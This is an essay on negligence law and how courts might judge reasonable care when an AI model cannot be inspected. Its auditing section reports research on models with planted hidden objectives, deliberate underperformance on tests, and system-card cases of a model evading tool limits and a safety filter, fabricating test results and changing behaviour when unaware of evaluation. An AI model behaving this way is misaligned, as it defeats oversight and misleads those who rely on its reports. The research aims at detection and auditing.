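# Reasonable care when deploying an AI model that cannot be inspected

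## Negligence law and the argument for judging care by testing

Negligence is the part of tort law (the law of civil wrongs) that makes people pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that everyone in the United States has a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure people whom their activities foreseeably put at risk, or damage their property. Companies that build or use artificial intelligence already owe that duty, whether or not a legislature has passed a law about AI. *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* (2026), by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group of English lawyers, takes a similar view. It finds "no conceptual reason" against applying negligence to AI failures, though it seems from the Law Gazette's reporting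 that no English court had yet done so.

Reasonable care is harder to define. Nobody can yet inspect the inside of an advanced AI model and determine what it will do. But a company can test the model before release and monitor it afterwards, so a natural proposal is to judge the company's care by how well it does both.

### The elements of negligence

Suppose a household goods retailer puts a chatbot on its website. A customer asks how to get mould and limescale off a bathroom wall, and the chatbot replies that bleach works better with a dash of acidic descaler. The customer already has both products at home and mixes them. The mixture gives off chlorine gas, and the customer spends two weeks in hospital with damaged lungs.

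The retailer pays an AI company to use the model behind the chatbot. The AI company is the developer, the firm that trains a model and offers it to others, and the retailer is the deployer, the one that puts the model to use with the public or in a business. One firm can be both, as when an AI company runs its own chatbot. The customer bought nothing that day, so no contract settles who bears the loss. In such cases the answer often depends on the tort of negligence, as the law firm Slaughter and May notes in *New statement on liability for AI harms*.

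To win, the customer must show duty, breach, causation and damage, each as more likely than not. Choi (2024) notes in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* that scholars count four elements or five, depending on whether they count causation once or twice. Jurors hear a shorter version. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 400. Negligence* (2024), the plaintiff must prove that the defendant was negligent, that the plaintiff was harmed, and that the negligence was a substantial factor in causing the harm. The list omits duty because the judge decides it.

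The customer should have little trouble establishing that the retailer owed a duty of care. The retailer's own activity created a risk of bodily injury, and Choi observes that duty is uncontested in most negligence cases. Whether the developer owed a duty is less certain, at least in England. According to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* (2026), the Taskforce concluded that a business cannot avoid responsibility just because a chatbot produced the false information, but that developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for unforeseeable harm further down the line. Bristows' *Can AI be sued?*, a law firm's note on the draft statement, describes a narrower case in which a developer is unlikely to owe a duty because someone uses its model for an unforeseeable purpose and a firm further along the supply chain tested too little. Advice about cleaning products is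 a foreseeable use of a shop's chatbot, so the developer in the example could not rely heavily on unforeseeability.

The rest of the argument depends on breach, which means that the retailer's conduct fell short of reasonable care, the precautions that a reasonably careful firm would have taken in the same circumstances. The standard is objective. According to Choi, a person who builds AI models cannot plead ignorance of a commonly used technique but need not have adopted cutting-edge research. The jury decides whether conduct fell short when reasonable minds can differ, as Steenson (2023) explains, and it gets no technical definition of reasonable care. Under the California instruction that Ramakrishnan quotes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), jurors decide how "a reasonably careful person would have acted" in the defendant's situation. If the customer's lawyers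 learn that the retailer's staff spent one afternoon asking the chatbot about delivery times and refunds but never asked it about the chemicals the shop sells, they would allege that this omission was the breach.

Causation has two parts. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a summary of American tort law that courts often follow, the test for the factual part is whether the injury would still have happened if the defendant had not acted as it did. Reynolds and Scales (2010) quote this test in *New Duty and Causation Analysis*. The relevant conduct is the careless part of what the defendant did. Ramakrishnan discusses a similar case, in which a model gives advice that causes physical injury and its developer had tested it too little. Besides proving those two facts, the plaintiff must show that more testing would have prevented the injury, perhaps because the developer would have held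 the model back or added a safeguard. So the customer has to argue that a few dozen questions about chemicals would have turned up the bleach answer, and that the retailer would then have done something about it.

The other part, proximate cause, excludes harm too remote or unforeseeable for the defendant to be held responsible. According to Choi, the precise manner of injury is unimportant if the general nature of the harm was foreseeable. Nobody needs to have foreseen this descaler and this bathroom, because poisoning by mixed cleaning products is a familiar household accident.

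Finally, damage means an injury of a kind that courts compensate. Risky conduct that hurts nobody doesn't support a claim. In Choi's example, a driver who runs a red light and hits no one gets a ticket but faces no negligence claim. Lung damage plainly qualifies. If the chatbot had instead persuaded the customer to buy a useless steam cleaner, a negligence claim would probably fail, because courts compensate purely financial or purely emotional harm only in narrow circumstances.

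Under strict liability, unlike negligence, an injured person does not have to prove carelessness. Products liability applies to those who sell or distribute a defective product. Some of its rules are strict, and others come close to negligence.

### The Hand formula

The best-known attempt to define a reasonable precaution comes from a dispute about a barge. In January 1944 the *Anna C*, loaded with flour, lay at a Manhattan pier. Men from the tug *Carroll* readjusted its mooring lines while moving other vessels, and the lines gave way. The barge drifted downriver until a tanker's propeller broke a hole in its hull. Nearby tugs had pumps and could have kept it afloat. But the bargee, the attendant who should have been on board, had been ashore for twenty-one hours, so nobody noticed the leak and the barge sank.

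The court had to decide whether the barge's owner was itself careless in leaving her unattended, which would reduce what it could recover from the others. Judge Learned Hand, in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), wrote that no general rule could settle this, because the owner's duty depended on three variables: the probability that the barge would break away (P), the gravity of the injury if she did (L, for loss), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). Omitting a precaution is negligent if

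B < P × L.

Hand put no figures into the formula. He held only that the owner should have had someone aboard during the working hours of daylight, unless the bargee had an excuse, and the owner therefore bore a third of the loss from the sinking. He did not decide whether anyone had to be aboard at night, when the custom of the harbour might settle the question, and he added that the barge "must not be the bargee's prison".

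Suppose that, without precautions, there is a 2% chance each year that the retailer's chatbot gives advice that seriously injures someone, and that such an injury costs $2 million. The expected harm is $40,000 a year. For $15,000, the retailer could question the chatbot about every hazardous product it sells and block the bad answers, which would cut the chance of injury to 0.5%. The cost of this precaution should be weighed against the harm it prevents, which is 1.5% of $2 million, or $30,000. Because the precaution costs less than that, omitting it is negligent. The retailer could also remove the remaining 0.5% risk by paying chemists $300,000 a year to read every answer before it goes out. That would prevent only $10,000 of expected harm, so omitting it is not negligent. On this reckoning, a customer injured because of the remaining risk has no claim against the retailer, however bad the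 injury.

Few juries do this arithmetic. The Restatement, as reproduced in H2O's open casebook chapter *Breach of Duty*, lists the same three considerations in words: the foreseeable likelihood of harm, its foreseeable severity, and the burden of precautions to eliminate or reduce the risk. The Restatement calls these the "primary factors", so others may also count.

Estimating P is the harder problem. Hand could reason from what people knew about New York Harbor in wartime, including the short January days and the constant movement of barges. A retailer with a new chatbot has no comparable experience to draw on, and it cannot get the figure from the model's internals either.

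### Three ways a model can be uninspectable

A model is a mathematical function that turns inputs into outputs. Ramakrishnan's simplest example is y = 3x + 1, and anyone who sees that formula can work out the output for any number. A large language model is also a function, but it contains billions of numbers, called weights, arranged in successive grids. It converts a customer's question into numbers, multiplies them by each grid in turn, and converts the result back into words.

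A learning algorithm sets those weights, which start out more or less random. It feeds the model a piece of text such as "The cat sat on a", compares the model's prediction of the next word with the real one, and adjusts the weights to make the next prediction slightly better. It repeats this across much of the text on the internet, and further rounds of training shape the model into something that answers questions. In a conventional program, a programmer would have written a rule about bleach, which an expert witness could find and read out in court. The trained model contains no such written rule, so even someone who printed every weight would have to run the chatbot to find out how it answers a question about descaler.

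Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement on liability* notes, among other challenges, that it may be difficult to assess whether developers took reasonable care in programming software that has developed through processes opaque to them.

However, "uninspectable" can mean several things, and in practice a model can be uninspectable in one sense but not another. In the strongest sense, which is scientific, nobody can interpret the model's internals well enough to establish how it will behave, not even the developer with every weight on its own servers. Researchers in a field called interpretability are trying to change that.

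A model may also be uninspectable to one party because another party keeps it closed. Most leading developers let customers only send inputs and receive outputs, which is called black-box access. The retailer has only this kind of access. The developer has white-box access, which lets it examine the weights and the activity inside the model as it runs. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, which removes the obstacle of access but not the scientific one.

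Inspection can also be expensive. Even if it is possible and the party concerned has access, it might take a team of specialists many months. Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin, two tort scholars whom Ramakrishnan discusses, had a similar fear that trials over automated vehicles would turn into examinations of "esoteric, alleged engineering failures", at needless cost to courts and accident victims.

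Each kind of obstacle affects the question of breach differently. It makes little sense to blame a firm for omitting an inspection that nobody could perform, but a lack of access may result from a contract that the retailer chose to sign. Expense is part of B, the burden of taking precautions.

### Evaluation, red-teaming and monitoring

The remaining option is to study the model from outside. An evaluation is a planned test of what a model can do or tends to do, judged from its outputs. The retailer might write 400 questions about the products on its shelves, put them to the chatbot, and count the answers that recommend something dangerous. This gives a rate, which is at least the right kind of quantity to help estimate P. Developers run larger evaluations for more serious dangers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review commissioned by the British government, recommends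 evaluations of capabilities "to assess potentially dangerous behaviours" as one of several layers of protection, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*.

Red-teaming is a deliberate search for inputs or situations that make a model behave harmfully. A red-teamer at the retailer would misspell the product names, pose as a professional cleaner, and complain that the last suggestion was too weak. The red-teamer succeeds by finding one way to get the bleach answer, even if ordinary customers would seldom stumble on it. Red-teaming therefore reveals a good deal about what can go wrong but rather little about how often it will.

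Monitoring means watching a model's use and behaviour after release to detect and stop harm. It can involve software that flags any answer naming two hazardous products, staff who read the flagged conversations, and someone with the authority to switch the chatbot off. Monitoring depends on keeping control of the model. Ramakrishnan points out that a developer that provides its model as a service can go on correcting its behaviour and suspending users, but one that has published the weights can do neither.

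### The argument

Both sides in court already argue about care in terms of testing. The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after a chatbot allegedly encouraged him, claims that OpenAI cut months of planned safety evaluation to a week. OpenAI answered that it had tested the model thoroughly before release and that the model had passed. Neither claim is about the model's weights. The argument behind such claims has five premises.

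1. Negligence judges the defendant's conduct, not the mechanism inside the thing that did the harm.
2. The relevant harms are foreseeable, and a firm can look for them from outside the model.
3. Test results and monitoring say enough about how the model behaves in use.
4. Courts can tell adequate testing from inadequate testing.
5. A standard of care based on testing encourages firms to test.

Therefore courts can define reasonable care in deploying an uninspectable model by the evaluations, red-teaming and monitoring done around it.

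Premise 1 is a claim about legal doctrine, and Ramakrishnan defends it by analogy. In suits over car design, courts look at the manufacturer's policies, its release decisions and overall fatality rates. In suits over negligent hiring or supervision, they look at accident rates and the quality of training. Courts decide whether a person was careless without examining the neuroscience, and on this view they don't need to examine the inner workings of a neural network either.

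Premise 2 is a reply to developers who say that nobody could have predicted what their model would do. Choi argues that even if the behaviour really was unpredictable, the developer likely remains responsible for "sending out a volatile system without proper controls". Van der Merwe and colleagues add that warnings from experts, and from AI companies themselves, will help plaintiffs show that serious misuse was foreseeable. The premise also assumes that a firm which can foresee poisoning can think of questions that would reveal the dangerous advice.

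Premise 3 is a statistical claim, unlike the legal steps before it. The retailer's 400 questions are a sample, but customers depend on how the model handles the far larger and stranger set of things people actually type. Under premise 3, the model's results on the sample are a good enough guide to how it will handle that larger set, at least when someone keeps monitoring it after release.

Premise 4 concerns judges and juries, who must decide whether 400 questions were enough, whether they were the right ones, and whether an afternoon of red-teaming was a serious attempt. The parties would bring expert witnesses, as they do in cases about cars and drugs.

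Premise 5 gives a reason to want such a standard, besides its being workable. Van der Merwe and colleagues argue that a developer that takes substantial precautions lowers both the risk of injuring people and the risk that a court will hold it liable if it does. In Ramakrishnan's imagined example, a general counsel can tell the firm's leadership that following or exceeding best practice in testing will give some protection in court.

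The word "define" makes the conclusion stronger than the claim that a jury may count testing as evidence of care, alongside other evidence. Under the argument, a firm has taken reasonable care if, and only if, it tested and monitored adequately and acted on what it found, even if it never looked inside the model. A retailer that finds the bleach answer in its evaluation, files the report and launches the chatbot anyway is therefore negligent, even though it tested well.

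## Whether reasonable care requires looking inside the model

According to the argument's first premise, negligence depends on the defendant's conduct, not on the mechanism inside the thing that caused the harm. If so, the customer who breathed chlorine gas can win without explaining how the retailer's chatbot arrived at its answer. But the model's internals could still matter, because a firm's decision not to inspect them is also part of its conduct.

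### Judging behaviour without the mechanism

In December 2017, a self-driving car belonging to Cruise, a General Motors company, started to change lanes in San Francisco, then returned to its original lane and knocked over Oscar Nilsson, a motorcyclist who had moved into the gap. Nilsson sued General Motors. *Robot Ipsa Loquitur* (Casey, 2019) describes his complaint as probably the first in an American court to accuse a robot of negligence. The complaint alleged that the car had veered into the next lane without regard for a passing motorist, an allegation that a lawyer could also have made against a human driver.

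Casey thinks courts can handle most accidents involving complex machines in this way, because they already do it with people. Drivers make snap judgments that nobody fully understands, but collision trials rarely turn into disputes between experts about attention and reaction times. Courts rely on simpler yardsticks such as traffic codes, driving tests and safety standards. Casey sees no reason why similar yardsticks wouldn't work for software, such as performance metrics, data audits, pilot schemes, and safety tests in simulation or on real roads.

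Courts have found fault even when nobody could identify what went wrong inside the machine. Several plaintiffs alleged that a software error had made their Toyotas accelerate suddenly. Extensive investigations never identified the exact error, but an Oklahoma jury still awarded $3 million. It applied *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), a rule that lets a jury infer fault from the circumstances of an accident. The case is good evidence that a plaintiff can win without finding the faulty line of code, but weaker evidence that nobody needs to look for it, since these plaintiffs had looked at length.

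In 2019, Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin feared trials about esoteric engineering, but Abraham now seems more optimistic about ordinary tort law. In *Untangling AI Liability* (2026), Abraham and Sharkey argue that the supposed black-box obstacles can be overcome where liability depends on outcomes rather than on anyone's state of mind or how the AI reached its decision. Their examples include the objective standard of reasonable conduct, the rules on defective product design, and torts such as defamation. They think opacity is an easier problem than deciding whether to apply one liability rule to all AI or different rules to different uses.

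This is most convincing for a tort like defamation, where a court can read what the chatbot wrote without looking inside the model. In negligence the jury must also decide what the retailer should have done beforehand. That depends partly on what a careful firm could have found out, which the model's opacity may affect.

### Errors that nobody can recognise

Other scholars think opacity is a serious problem for negligence. Ramakrishnan cites Yavar Bathaee's 2018 article on the AI black box and "the failure of intent and causation" as an example. Selbst's *Negligence and AI's Human Users* (2020) discusses the difficulty about care, as opposed to causation, at more length.

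Selbst is mainly concerned with people who use AI to help them make decisions, such as a doctor whose software recommends injecting a drug or sending a patient home. The law expects the doctor to understand the tool well enough to use it carefully. But doctors want such tools because the tools can find patterns that people can't see. When the software recommends something surprising, the doctor may have no way to tell whether it is an insight or a mistake. Selbst points out that no theory of negligence imposes liability for harm that greater care could not have prevented. The software might reduce the total number of injuries, but the patients it did injure would regularly lose in court, because the errors would be statistical certainties built into the technology and nobody's fault.

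With most new technologies, courts gradually learn what careful use looks like. Selbst doubts they will learn this quickly enough with AI, because companies keep their systems secret, and the systems change fast and behave differently in different settings. He suggests that negligence law may not adapt unless legislation requires developers to build AI "interpretably and transparently, at a minimum".

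I find it useful to separate two kinds of error here.

Anyone who knows a little household chemistry can see that the bleach answer is wrong, so a tester can mark 400 such answers without knowing anything about the model's weights. A doctor facing one surprising recommendation has no similar way to check it. The hospital or the developer can check more easily, by comparing thousands of past recommendations with what happened to the patients. Selbst's objection is therefore strongest for the individual user and weaker for the firm that chose to release or deploy the tool.

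Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favours strict liability, similarly argues that if science offers no way to predict or prevent a harmful behaviour, a court cannot name any reasonable precaution that the developer omitted. Ramakrishnan answers that the developer could have declined to release the model. He cites *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), an English case in which Lord Reid said that people shouldn't play cricket on a ground where they cannot do so without substantial risk. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty if it markets a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan also looked for AI developers that, when sued over a model's dangerous behaviour, had argued that the behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. He found none, and the developers that were sued had all claimed instead that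 they took reasonable precautions.

His answer seems right, and it makes it hard to rely on ignorance as a defence. A developer that understands little about its model needs some other good reason to think that releasing it is safe. That reason will usually come from testing, but it might also come from inspection.

### Inspection as an untaken precaution

Suppose that some inspection is possible and a firm skips it. The Hand formula applies to inspection as it does to any other precaution, except that inspection only produces information. It prevents harm only if the model has a fault that testing missed, the inspection finds it, and the firm then does something about it. Assuming that the firm would act, omitting the inspection is negligent if

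B < F × D × L,

where B is the cost of inspecting, F is the probability that the model has a dangerous fault that testing missed, D is the probability that inspection would find that fault, and L is the harm the fault would cause.

If a model is uninspectable in the scientific sense, D is zero, so the right-hand side is zero and no firm is negligent for skipping the inspection, however cheap it is. But D may be small rather than zero, and then the size of the harm matters a great deal. Ramakrishnan imagines a catastrophe that would cost $200 billion. A $50 million safety regime leaves a 0.5% risk of it, and a $200 million regime leaves 0.1%. The extra $150 million prevents $800 million of expected harm, so Hand's rule would require it. (Ramakrishnan uses the example for a different purpose, to discuss developers that could never pay for such a disaster.) A $20 million inspection programme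 would be worth its cost if it cut the probability of this catastrophe by more than a hundredth of a percentage point. Nobody can measure a change that small, so the formula gives little practical help in the cases where inspection seems most worthwhile.

When the obstacle to inspection is lack of access, reasonable care requires different things of deployers and developers. The retailer has only black-box access, but it could have chosen a model with published weights and hired specialists to examine it. In the earlier example, questioning the chatbot about hazardous products still left $10,000 a year of expected harm. Even a perfect inspection could prevent no more than that, and the specialists would cost far more, so the retailer is not negligent for not hiring them. It has less excuse for failing to read the developer's published safety report or to ask whether anyone examined the model's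 internals, since either would take an afternoon at most.

The developer's calculation covers many more customers. Suppose 5,000 businesses use the same model and each has $10,000 a year of remaining expected harm, for a total of $50 million a year. If a $2 million inspection would prevent a tenth of this, it would save $5 million, so omitting it would be negligent. The developer already has white-box access and can spread the cost of using it over everyone who relies on the model.

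Where expense is the obstacle, whether reasonable care requires inspection can change as the tools get cheaper, even if the law stays the same. Choi's distinction between commonly used techniques and cutting-edge research suggests that a developer need not adopt every new method at once. But a developer cannot always wait for its competitors, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution, as Hand wrote in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932).

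### What inspection adds to testing

Much therefore depends on D, the chance that inspection finds what testing missed. One way to study it is to plant a fault in a model and ask people to find it. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, a form of reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how training scores a model's answers), and to conceal it. Four teams who did not know the objective then investigated the model, and three of them found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). In another such exercise in 2025, black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

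These results are encouraging for inspection, but a contest between four teams shows little about how much each tool contributed, and the organisers can't rerun it with people who already know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues avoided this problem by using an AI agent, which can start afresh every time. They made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the versions not to confess. The agent investigated every version 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour in each run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

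With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The most effective additions were black-box tools that used a second model to write many varied prompts. One supplied the opening words of the tested model's answer, another made the tested model write the user's next message, and a third gave it raw text to continue. These tools raised the success rate to between 51.6% and 58.0%.

White-box tools helped less. On the versions that were easiest to audit, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On versions with the more robust training against confession, the agent did slightly worse with them than with chat alone. One tool, which altered the model's internal activity to make it more honest, cut the overall success rate to 22.3%. The altered model often confessed to faults it didn't have, and the agent wasted time on them.

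Inspection did help in some cases. Some versions gave sceptical answers about AI regulation, but only when a conversation turned to specific legislation. On one of these, the agent found the bias in 1 of 16 runs using chat alone. It succeeded in 8 of 16 when it also had a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into "features" that people can label. The features pointed to AI governance, so the agent could ask about that topic. But with two of the black-box tools, it succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on the same version.

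If these results carried over to commercial models, a developer accused of never looking inside could reply that the money was better spent on more varied questions. But Sheshadri and colleagues note that they used only one base model for their main results, and that deliberately planted behaviours may be easier to find than those that emerge during ordinary training. The agent also sometimes failed to use good evidence, so a more capable investigator might get more from the same tools. When a version was cheating on programming tests, for example, the sparse autoencoder turned up features about the format of programming problems, but the agent kept asking generic questions about code. The best black-box tools also need more control over the model's input and output than a chat window gives, so a deployer may not be able to use them.

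Some methods fall between testing and inspection. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a technique that retrains a limited part of a model on a small, fixed set of examples to reveal hidden behaviours. The auditor can use it without knowing what triggers a behaviour or searching for the right prompt, but must be able to retrain the model, so query access alone is not enough. The results come from controlled settings, and the technique has not yet been compared with other auditing methods.

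Evidence about commercial models comes mostly from system cards, the reports that developers publish about a model's abilities and risks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company withheld from general release in April, describes a large-scale search of the model's internal activity during training. Researchers chose features that corresponded to concepts such as deception and unsafe behaviour. They flagged transcripts in which one was unusually active, used another model to sort the transcripts, and read the most worrying.

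Researchers used signals from inside the model to flag transcripts. In one, Mythos Preview had searched the computer for files about how its work would be scored. In another, it had got round the limits on its tools by running commands through an application menu. Anyone who read these transcripts could also have seen the behaviour. Inspection is valuable when there are too many transcripts to read, but a good automated reader might have picked out the same ones.

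Another case comes closer to showing something that outside testing would miss. After a safety filter stopped the model from writing a dangerous permissions setting into a script, the model wrote the script so that the user could add the setting later. Features related to secrecy and evasion were active as it did so, although the text didn't mention concealment. But the output of a second tool, which turns internal activity into sentences, described the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic concluded that the features tracked evading a check, not a belief that doing so was wrong. The ordinary filter caught the workaround too.

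It would be hard to base a release decision on evidence like this alone. Anthropic warns that the second tool can invent details, and that its analyses covered early versions of the model, which may not behave like the final one. A feature's label also does not reliably predict how the feature will affect behavior. When researchers strongly amplified features associated with rule-breaking, the model often became less likely to break the rule.

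Later system cards use inspection mainly to explain behaviour. In June 2026, Anthropic reported signs that Claude Mythos 5 internally represented some of its reckless actions as transgressive while taking them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, describes an early version of the model that rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game. The model reported that one strategy "wins decisively" in its runs, though it could not run the game. The readout of its internal activity described the passage as a "fabricated-but-plausible experimental summary".

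A careful reader could have told from the conversation that the test never took place. The readout added evidence that the false report was not simple confusion, which may help the developer choose a remedy. But Anthropic had applied the method to transcripts that its behavioural monitoring had already flagged, so the results could not show how many faults that monitoring had missed. The company did not consider any of the patterns it found a sign of significant misalignment.

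Access to a model's internals also allows experiments that questioning cannot match. When Anthropic suppressed the internal signs of evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.6, the model became modestly more cooperative with misuse, according to a passage from the company's report quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*. This is perhaps the clearest reason to think that D is above zero, because ordinary tests are likely to miss a fault that a model shows only when it does not detect that it is being tested.

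### A developer that tests well but does not look inside

Suppose a developer has white-box access to a new model and working tools for inspecting it. The developer tests the model thoroughly from the outside, acts on everything it finds, and releases the model without using the inspection tools. A fault that the tests missed then injures people.

Suppose the inspection would have cost $300,000, there was a 2% chance that a serious fault had survived the tests, and such a fault would cause $500 million of harm. If inspection finds one such fault in ten, it prevents $1 million of expected harm, and the developer was negligent to omit it. If it finds only one in a hundred, it prevents $100,000, and omitting it was not negligent. The quality of the outside testing affects the 2% figure but doesn't establish which detection rate is right.

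At trial, the developer would rely on results like those of Sheshadri and colleagues, in which better questioning revealed more than inspection. The injured people would cite Anthropic's system cards as proof that a developer can inspect a commercial model at scale, but they would still have to show that inspection would have caught this particular fault. On the present evidence, the developer probably has the better case for most kinds of harm. That case is weaker if the possible harm is catastrophic and the developer already has the tools, because even a poor chance of finding the fault may justify inspection.

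Premise 1 still holds, since the jury would be judging the developer's decision and would not need to understand the network. The conclusion that adequate testing and monitoring amount to reasonable care, even if the firm never looked inside the model, is less secure. It holds only as long as looking inside would add too little to justify its cost.

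## Foreseeable harm and the duty to test

A jury must decide which harms the retailer should have foreseen, even if it never looks inside the model. Premise 2 is that the relevant harms are foreseeable and that a firm can look for them from outside the model. A reader could accept the first claim and doubt the second, because a firm may know that chatbots sometimes give dangerous advice without knowing which questions will prompt it.

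### The type of harm and the path to it

A harm is foreseeable if a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have recognised beforehand that the conduct might cause it. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026) explains that American courts can consider foreseeability at three stages of the same case. A judge may consider it when deciding whether the defendant owed a duty. The jury considers it when deciding breach, because the precautions required depend on how likely and how severe the foreseeable harm was. The jury considers it again for proximate cause, when it compares the actual injury with the risk that made the conduct careless.

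Whether a harm was foreseeable often depends on how broadly someone describes it. Plaintiffs prefer a broad description that gives the type of harm, such as poisoning by mixed cleaning products, while defendants prefer a narrow one that gives the path by which it came about, such as a single message about both mould and limescale.

Courts use the broad description when deciding breach. Abungu takes an example from Jonathan Cardi, a tort scholar, in which two friends drink the same amount and drive home. One hits a mailbox, and the other hits a parked car and kills two teenagers. They are equally negligent, because each exposed other people to the same range of dangers. The jury has to judge them on what they knew or should have known when they set off.

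How the harm came about matters more for proximate cause, where a plaintiff can lose because the chain of events was unexpected. But courts accept some unusual chains. In *Bunting v. Hogsett*, a nineteenth-century railway case, a collision sent an engine out of control around a circular track until it crashed again and injured a passenger. The court held that the injury was foreseeable, and the chain from a chatbot's answer to chlorine gas in a bathroom is much shorter.

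### Unpredictability as a design choice

Abungu, a research affiliate at the Institute for Law & AI, writes about AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little or no human oversight. In one example from the article, a hospital uses an agent to schedule treatments and assign operating rooms. The agent wrongly moves a critical heart patient down the list, and the patient dies. The developer argues that the mistake came from an interaction between the agent's planning and the hospital's data, and that no reasonable developer could have anticipated that interaction.

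Abungu thinks courts should resist this defence because developers chose to build systems that behave unpredictably. The argument starts from abstraction, which every design involves to some degree. Selbst and two co-authors give the example of a coffee machine, whose engineers specify that water and beans go in and coffee comes out, but leave aside where the beans come from. AI developers make a similar choice when they specify a goal and let a learning algorithm find a way to reach it. They could have used written rules or a simple decision tree, which people can read, but they preferred large neural networks because these are more accurate and can do more. Abungu concludes that developers should not escape liability by pointing to opacity that their own choices produced.

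One objection is that AI companies spend heavily on making their models interpretable. Abungu answers that the companies are trying to repair a problem they created and still put performance first. Another objection is that the whole industry builds models this way. Abungu replies that courts have often found an industry's ordinary practice careless.

Abungu would reform the law on duty, because a judge can end the case at that stage before a jury hears it. Abungu would leave breach and proximate cause alone, because juries already weigh the facts there and a careful developer needs a chance to defend itself. Oregon courts in effect presume foreseeability when deciding duty, so they need no reform. Iowa and Nebraska courts presume a duty but allow policy reasons to override it, and Abungu would limit those reasons to extraordinary ones such as national security.

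Courts in New York and some other states look closely at the particular facts, so the patient's family might have to show at the outset that the developer could have foreseen this specific scheduling error. Abungu proposes that these courts ask only whether someone suffered a personal injury through an agent's misuse, malfunction or misalignment (behaviour that conflicts with what people intended). The hospital case would then reach a jury.

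One weakness in the claim about choice is that nobody knows how to write a decision tree that does what a large language model does, so the developer's real alternative was often to offer no such product. Offering it was still a choice, but a court can't assess that choice without considering what people would have lost without the product. The proposed category also gives testers little help. "Misalignment" would get a case past the judge because it covers almost any injury an agent might cause, but nobody can write a test for misalignment in general. A tester at the hospital needs a specific failure to test for, such as the agent ranking an urgent heart patient below a routine hip replacement. Whether the developer or the hospital should have thought of that test is a question about breach, and the proposal doesn't change the law on breach.

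### Behaviour that nobody anticipated

Yavar Bathaee asks how a reasonable person could foresee what a system will do if the people who built it cannot. Abungu also discusses Yaniv Benhamou and Justine Ferland, who argue that developers and operators cannot know which tests would be enough, because nobody can forecast all the ways an AI might cause harm. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, agrees that developers and deployers cannot entirely foresee how AI systems will act. But by Abungu's account, Herbosch still thinks negligence law can handle such cases, as long as the general category of harm was foreseeable.

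Some versions of the objection confuse explaining a harmful output with predicting it. According to *Holding AI Accountable* (Lior, 2024), companies that develop AI often say they cannot know how an algorithm reached a harmful decision. That may well be true, but the retailer could have found the bleach answer by asking the model the question.

The objection is stronger when the type of harm is new. Larger models sometimes have abilities that smaller ones lack, and a developer might release one that does something no tester thought to look for. Dilan Esper and Gregory Keating, whom Abungu discusses, point out that liability for truly unforeseeable harm is unlikely to make anyone more careful, because people cannot guard against what they cannot anticipate.

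Ramakrishnan answers that the developer could have declined to release the model. But economists of tort law distinguish between how carefully people do something and how much of it they do, and his answer has to overcome that distinction. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a truck driver who takes a long route to the grocery store because it is prettier. The detour puts a few more pedestrians at risk, but hardly any judge would let a jury find the driver negligent for choosing it. Gabriel Weil similarly treats releasing an advanced model as a decision to engage in a dangerous activity, which negligence law does not cover if the developer then conducts the activity carefully.

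Ramakrishnan finds it more natural to describe such a release as carelessness in developing and releasing models. He says courts can still find it negligent even if it counts as a decision about how much of an activity to do. They tolerate a driver taking the scenic route because society accepts driving for pleasure. No similar norm permits a firm to release a potentially dangerous model on the grounds that its harmful behaviour would be hard to predict. He thinks a developer that told a court it had no means of reducing the risk would invite punitive damages, which courts award to punish reckless or malicious conduct.

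On this view the developer need not have foreseen the particular behaviour, as long as it knew, or should have known, that a substantial risk remained after testing. This seems right for a model that could do great harm, but much depends on what counts as "substantial". Every new product carries some unknown risk, and a court that treated any such risk as carelessness would in effect be imposing strict liability. The retailer's chatbot can do only limited damage, however strangely it behaves, because it can only talk. An agent that can rearrange a hospital's operating list deserves more suspicion, especially if nobody can quickly reverse what it does.

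### What testing would have revealed

A retailer may not know that its chatbot will recommend mixing bleach with descaler, but the law can still attribute that knowledge to the firm if it would have found out by taking reasonable care. Lawyers call this constructive knowledge. For an AI model, it is usually what the firm would have learned by testing. A customer harmed by the advice must therefore show that a careful retailer would have run the test, and that the test would have revealed the dangerous answer. If the law counted only what a firm actually knew, a firm could protect itself by avoiding the tests most likely to reveal problems.

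American courts developed this idea in cases about ordinary products. Clarence Borel worked with asbestos insulation for 33 years and learned in 1969 that he had asbestosis, an incurable lung disease. He sued the manufacturers for failing to warn him. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), reproduced by Justia, the manufacturers argued that nobody could have foreseen the danger to insulation workers until about 1968. But a medical expert testified that dozens of articles about the effects of asbestos had appeared before 1935. No manufacturer had tested its product's effects on insulation workers or checked how much dust they breathed.

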